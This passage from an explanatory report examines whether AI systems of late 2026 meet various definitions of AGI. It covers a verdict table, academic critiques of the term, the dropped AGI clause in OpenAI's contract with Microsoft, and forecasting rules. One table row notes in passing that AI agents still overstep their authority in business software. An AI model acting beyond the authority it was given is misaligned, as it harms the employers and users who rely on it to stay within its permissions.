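The main objection is that most people could not do these tasks either. Forrester argues that several of them describe superintelligence, and accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts. The objection is fair for the prizewinning book, screenplay and discovery. A machine may fail only two tasks, so it must do at least one of those three even if it does all the others. The list includes such hard tasks partly because Marcus and Brundage drew it from two of Marcus's essays, one about AGI and the other about matching leading humans. Marcus also helped Hendrycks and colleagues write their definition, which is based on a well-educated adult and does not require Pulitzer-level writing.

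In another respect, the bet may be too easy. A reader commenting on Marcus and Brundage's post pointed out that the terms set no required success rate, so one lucky legal brief might count. An employer would want every brief to be free of invented cases.

### Verdicts by definition

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra against. That rules out a single verdict, but systems can still be compared with each definition separately. In the table, "not met" means that existing evidence shows that the best systems of late 2026 fall short, and "untested" means that nobody has published an adequate test of them.

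| Definition or test | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test, in short conversations | Met | Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time |
| Breadth alone, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig use the term | Met | Models attempt almost any request in words |
| Learning any human skill as efficiently as a person (ARC Prize) | Untested | Astra outdid people on one kind of puzzle |
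| "Competent AGI" on Google DeepMind's levels | Untested | No agreed list of tasks |
| Ten human abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Untested | GPT-5 scored 57%; no score for the latest models |
| "Generally smarter than humans" (OpenAI) | Untested | No agreed measure |
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Not met | Most physical work and many desk jobs are still out of reach |
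| Drop-in remote worker | Not met | No model met Epoch AI's standard for employees |
| Nearly every desk task in an office | Not met | Agents still overstep their authority and fail many tasks in business software |
| Turing-AGI test | Untested | No known trial |
| Employment test, for all jobs | Not met | Robots cannot do many manual jobs |
| Coffee test | Untested | No known full attempt |
| Robot college student test | Untested | No known attempt |
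| Marcus and Brundage's tasks | Not met | None of the ten by Marcus's count in September |
| High-level machine intelligence, for every task | Not met | Includes physical work such as wiring a house |

Both standards that AI has met allow frequent mistakes. The standards based on work allow fewer, because mistakes affect a customer or a colleague.

"Competent AGI" is the verdict most open to dispute. The standard for that level is the median skilled adult, and Astra performs well above it in mathematics and many other subjects. Forrester's title states that AGI is here but "just barely competent". A reader could reasonably agree when judging by written assignments alone, but not when also counting the discretion and follow-up that fill much of a secretary's day.

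The ten-ability test would be the easiest of the untested definitions to check, because evaluators have already used it on earlier models. The result would probably depend on long-term memory, GPT-5's weakest ability.

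## Is AGI a useful target?

AI systems in late 2026 meet some definitions of AGI and fail others, so it is fair to ask whether the term is still useful. Researchers have treated AGI as a goal, forecasters have tried to predict when it will arrive, and OpenAI and Microsoft wrote it into a contract, where a vague definition does much more harm than in a research plan.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares pursuing AGI to driving from New York to the San Francisco Bay Area. The travelers can disagree about where the Bay Area begins and still take the same road west. As they get close, they start to argue because one wants to go to Oakland and another to San Jose. On this view, a vague goal can be good enough for decades and then cause disputes as people approach it.

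The comparison fits the disputes of 2026 well, but it makes the early directions seem clearer than they were. OpenAI, for example, first sought general ability in games but found it mainly in text.

### The case for a shared goal

Adams and colleagues wrote their 2012 roadmap partly to bring researchers back from narrow programs to the goal of AI's founders, broad intelligence. A shared goal lets researchers compare results and gives them a reason to prefer methods that would carry over to other tasks, even when a narrow product would pay sooner. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart note in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) that the roadmap's goal was pragmatic and that Adams and colleagues offered their list of requirements only as a "convenient point of departure".

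Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI when it published its 2013 essay on AGI, argued that researchers often do useful work on something before anyone can define it exactly. Biologists, for example, spent decades mapping genes on chromosomes before they knew what a gene was made of. But genes already existed, so biologists could correct a poor definition by studying them more closely. AGI is something people want to build, so the definition they choose partly determines what they get.

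### Choices of value in a technical term

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart object that every definition of AGI contains judgments about what is worth doing, and that researchers often present these as technical decisions. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, which in philosophy means one that both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. When we call behaviour intelligent, we partly approve of it, so facts alone can't settle what belongs in the definition.

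Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find value judgments in most of the well-known definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it in terms of economically valuable work, which implies that other work matters less. The Levels of AGI grid leaves out physical tasks without explaining why, although they are no harder to specify than mental ones. Legg and Hutter measure how well an agent achieves any goals it has, so a machine that filled the world with paperclips could score very highly. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that intelligence might instead include working out which goals are worth pursuing. Developers who accepted that would try to build machines that could question their instructions.

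The clerical standard also depends on a judgment of this kind, since it counts a task only if someone is paid to do it. The paperwork people do for a sick relative or a local club can be just as demanding, but a machine could meet the standard even if it failed at any part of that work that nobody is paid to do.

A definition can depend on judgment and still be useful. Poverty lines depend on judgments about what people need, and governments use them to compare poverty from year to year. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't regard such judgments as a flaw, and mainly want researchers to make them openly. Their objection therefore counts more against definitions that leave these judgments unstated than against AGI as a goal.

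A larger group that includes Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li goes further in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*. They want the field to pursue many specific goals and to involve more disciplines and more of the people affected in choosing them. They concede that better definitions, such as the Levels of AGI, can reduce some of the problems. But they think that people are drawn to AGI because they want one grand goal, which conflicts with having many, and that the word has attracted too much hype for careful definitions to fix the problem.

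The point about hype looks stronger since September 2026, when two executives announced AGI without defining it. The group's proposed replacement, if the field must have a single goal, is supporting and benefiting human beings. This is less convincing, because it is even vaguer than AGI and nearly every AI company already claims to do it. Specific goals are better for judging a particular project, but they do nothing to prevent the drift into narrow products that worried Adams and colleagues.

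### General at which tasks?

The mathematician's version of the complaint is that "this system is an AGI" is an unfinished sentence, like "this town is to the north". Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, writes the finished version as AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B):

- A is the system.
- T is the set of tasks it might face.
- μ, the Greek letter mu, is the task distribution, or how likely each task is to come up.
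- Π, a capital pi, is the measure of performance.
- B is the budget of computing power, memory, practice, time and tools.

Majumdar argues that no single sentence can define AGI without specifying these things, and criticizes three popular attempts. "Human-level" has no fixed meaning, because people differ and nobody has settled which tasks or tools to allow. "Able to solve any problem" is impossible, because some well-defined problems, such as deciding whether any given program will ever stop, have no general solution. "Able to learn anything" conflicts with the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that every learning method does equally well when averaged over every possible world, including those with no patterns. A method can do better than others only if it suits the kind of world it is in.

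His first theorem is that a system can count as an AGI under one task distribution and not under another. To prove it, he takes one task the system does well and one it does badly, and imagines two workloads, each made up entirely of one of these tasks. The proof is valid, but nobody would call a workload of one task general. A definition that required a broad mix of tasks would exclude both workloads.

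Majumdar's second theorem shows that a system can stop qualifying as an AGI if its workload changes by more than the permitted failure rate. Suppose a standard lets a system fail at 5% of its tasks, and the system always fails at customs forms. If customs forms replaced 6% of its workload, it would fail at least 6% of the time and no longer qualify. The theorem doesn't support Majumdar's conclusion that "arbitrarily small" changes in the workload can have this effect. A system that fails less often than the limit allows will still qualify after a small enough change. If it fails at 1% of its tasks and the limit is 5%, it will stay within the limit after any change that affects up to 4% of the workload.

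He also argues that no computer procedure can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because particular systems can still be checked. The same kind of reasoning shows that no procedure can decide, for every possible payroll program, whether it will ever pay someone twice, but companies still test their payroll programs and can sometimes prove that a particular one is correct.

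Human competence also depends on the workload. A good clerk would fail if a tenth of the job became surgery, but we can still call the clerk competent because everyone knows roughly what clerks do. Majumdar's paper is best read as an argument for stating the workload. Some definitions based on work come close to this, since an evaluator can list an office's tasks, count how often each comes up, and allow the training and budget an employee would get.

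### Are people general?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, question using humans as the standard for general intelligence. They argue that people think their own intelligence is general because they rarely notice what they can't do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but programs that aren't especially hard to write play far better. Bats navigate by echoes better than people can. In their account, evolution made people specialists in surviving in the physical world who can also learn related tasks.

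They propose a different goal, which they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system would meet this goal if it could learn to outdo people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks they can't do. They would measure progress by how fast the system learns. They expect specialized systems to beat general ones, because a system has limited capacity and training on one task can make it worse at another. For example, they think different AIs should fold proteins and fold laundry.

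Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already replied that this argument about people confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said that with enough time, memory and data, a human brain could learn anything a computer can calculate. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can do only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks.

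That answer is correct, but most definitions of AGI ask only for a machine about as versatile as a person, whether or not that versatility counts as "general". Goldfeder and colleagues reply that the wording matters when it names the goal of a whole field, because researchers who think of humans as general may aim only to imitate them. This is a reasonable warning about the word, but a weak reason for an employer who wants human tasks done to stop using people as the standard.

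Measuring speed of learning is the most useful part of the proposal. It would test whether an agent can pick up a new office's procedures, which single-attempt trials cannot show. But evaluators still have to decide which tasks the system should learn. Goldfeder and colleagues limit these to tasks with "utility" but do not define the term. They therefore need the value judgments that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe and the task distribution that Majumdar asks for. Their goal is also more distant than most versions of AGI, because it requires a machine to be able to surpass people at every human task, including physical ones such as plumbing.

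The evidence for specialist systems is mixed. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, owes much of its success to a design made for that one problem, but GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, has contributed to new mathematics. Office work is a further reason to want breadth, because different kinds of request arrive together and whatever sorts them must understand each one well enough to send it to the right specialist. Goldfeder and colleagues allow for systems that pass tasks between many specialists, which is close to "patchwork AGI".

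### Would reaching AGI change anything?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that reaching AGI would have no consequences of its own. They contrast it with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. An explosion left no doubt that the project had succeeded, and the bombs helped end a war within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI's arrival to be neither obvious nor sudden.

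It would not be obvious that a newly released system was AGI, because the definitions people care about most depend on the world as well as on the system's abilities. For example, whether an AI can outperform medical researchers depends partly on whether anyone lets it run experiments on patients. On the day a company releases a system, nobody can know what effects it will eventually have.

AGI's economic impact would not be sudden because businesses have to develop products, train staff and reorganize their work before a new technology makes much difference. This took decades with electricity and computers. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about danger. They distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which depends on the access and authority people give it. They argue that people can decide not to let a system act without supervision, however capable it is.

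Events since then mostly support them. In 2025 they observed that no company had released a useful AI agent for booking travel. By September 2026 Astra could book a tennis court and fill in online forms. These abilities arrived through a series of ordinary product releases, with no threshold that everyone recognized, and the announcements that AGI had arrived did not make any system more capable.

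Adoption may be faster than the comparison with electricity suggests, though. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories to benefit fully from electric motors. An agent that works from the screen can use the software an office already has, and could help with the reorganization. Narayanan and Kapoor are extremely sceptical that such "drop-in" workers will let companies skip careful testing, and the trials at Epoch AI suggest they are right for now. If agents come to work as well as employees, adoption could take much less than decades.

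Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that they could be wrong about AI that improves itself. If AI sped up AI research without limit, some effects could be abrupt, and they want early warning of this. But definitions of AGI don't test for the ability to speed up AI research, so it makes more sense to monitor that ability directly.

"AGI Is Not a Milestone" goes too far in claiming that a company's declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses. At the time, Microsoft could have lost its rights to some of the world's most valuable software if OpenAI had made such a declaration.

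### The clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and according to Fortune (2025) it put in more than $13 billion over the following years. In return it got a licence covering only what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI technologies". In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traces how the companies handled this condition until they dropped it.

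*Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the companies' 2019 contract, made public during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter. OpenAI later explained that the six members of its nonprofit board would decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licence would not cover the resulting system (VentureBeat quotes the policy). OpenAI could therefore end much of what Microsoft had paid for by applying a definition with no agreed test. Fortune reports that Microsoft was said to be worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

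In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had made a further agreement in 2023. Under it, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Neither company had published the agreement. This threshold protected Microsoft better than the charter's wording, since OpenAI could not end the licence until its technology could earn enough to pay the investors in full. The threshold had little to do with intelligence, since a profit limit twice as high would have doubled the profit required for AGI. It also still required judgment, because it depended on what the systems could earn rather than what they had earned.

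In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Six months later, OpenAI (2026) announced a new agreement that replaced this condition with fixed dates.

| | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032; not exclusive |
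| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total limit |
| Cloud services | Developers could reach OpenAI's models only through Microsoft's cloud until AGI | OpenAI can use any cloud provider |

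The panel would have addressed the conflict of interest but not the vagueness of the term. The companies' announcement did not name the panel's members or give the definition they would use. In a joint statement in February, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said only that the contractual definition and the process had not changed. The experts would still have had to choose among the competing definitions, and large payments would have depended on their decision.

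OpenAI's April announcement does not mention AGI, but it says the payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported that it was gone. A date is a worse measure of machine intelligence than any of the earlier conditions, but the two companies can agree on whether it has passed.

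Just over four months later, OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". The remark did not affect the contract under its new terms. Under the October terms, a formal declaration that AGI had arrived would have sent the question to the panel and put Microsoft's exclusive rights in doubt.

### Questions with written rules

Forecasters need a way to tell whether a prediction came true, as well as a date. The Decoder reports that Sam Altman, who has called AGI "not a super useful term", and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, want to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They say they will define what that means when the time comes, so forecasters can't yet know what would count as meeting the goal.

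Forecasting websites deal with this by writing the rules for settling a question before anyone answers it. One long-running question on Metaculus asks when someone will announce the first general AI system. To count, a single system must be able to:

- pass a two-hour Turing test that includes text, images and sound, with judges who are trying to expose it
- assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from the instructions, using suitable robotic equipment
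- answer 90% of questions correctly on average across a wide-ranging set of academic and professional subjects, and at least 75% in every subject
- solve 90% of a set of programming problems like those in job interviews, at the first attempt

Sarma and colleagues report a five-year wait for Metaculus's AGI questions, which implies a date of about 2030 when counted from 2025. That figure covers several questions, so it is only approximate for this one, and it predates Astra and the autumn's mathematical results.

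With rules like these, two people who disagree about the meaning of intelligence can still agree on who won. Expert surveys lack this advantage when respondents interpret the question differently. But the date on which the question resolves may depend on an arbitrary detail. Current models are much better at exams and programming than at controlling robots, so the model car requirement could keep the question open for years after machines had learned to run an office. Written rules can also be too easy to satisfy. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize another Metaculus question, on "human-machine intelligence parity", because it relies on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Developers can train systems to pass such exams without making them useful at work.

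Sarma and colleagues advise governments to plan around events narrower than the arrival of AGI, and to base each decision on the evidence that bears on it. They suggest watching, for example, for AI systems automating more than half of AI research, which would be a reason to stop assuming that powerful AI is decades away. For employment policy, they recommend responding to observed job losses and changes in productivity. A labour ministry deciding whether to retrain clerks can count how many have lost their jobs without agreement on whether AGI has arrived.
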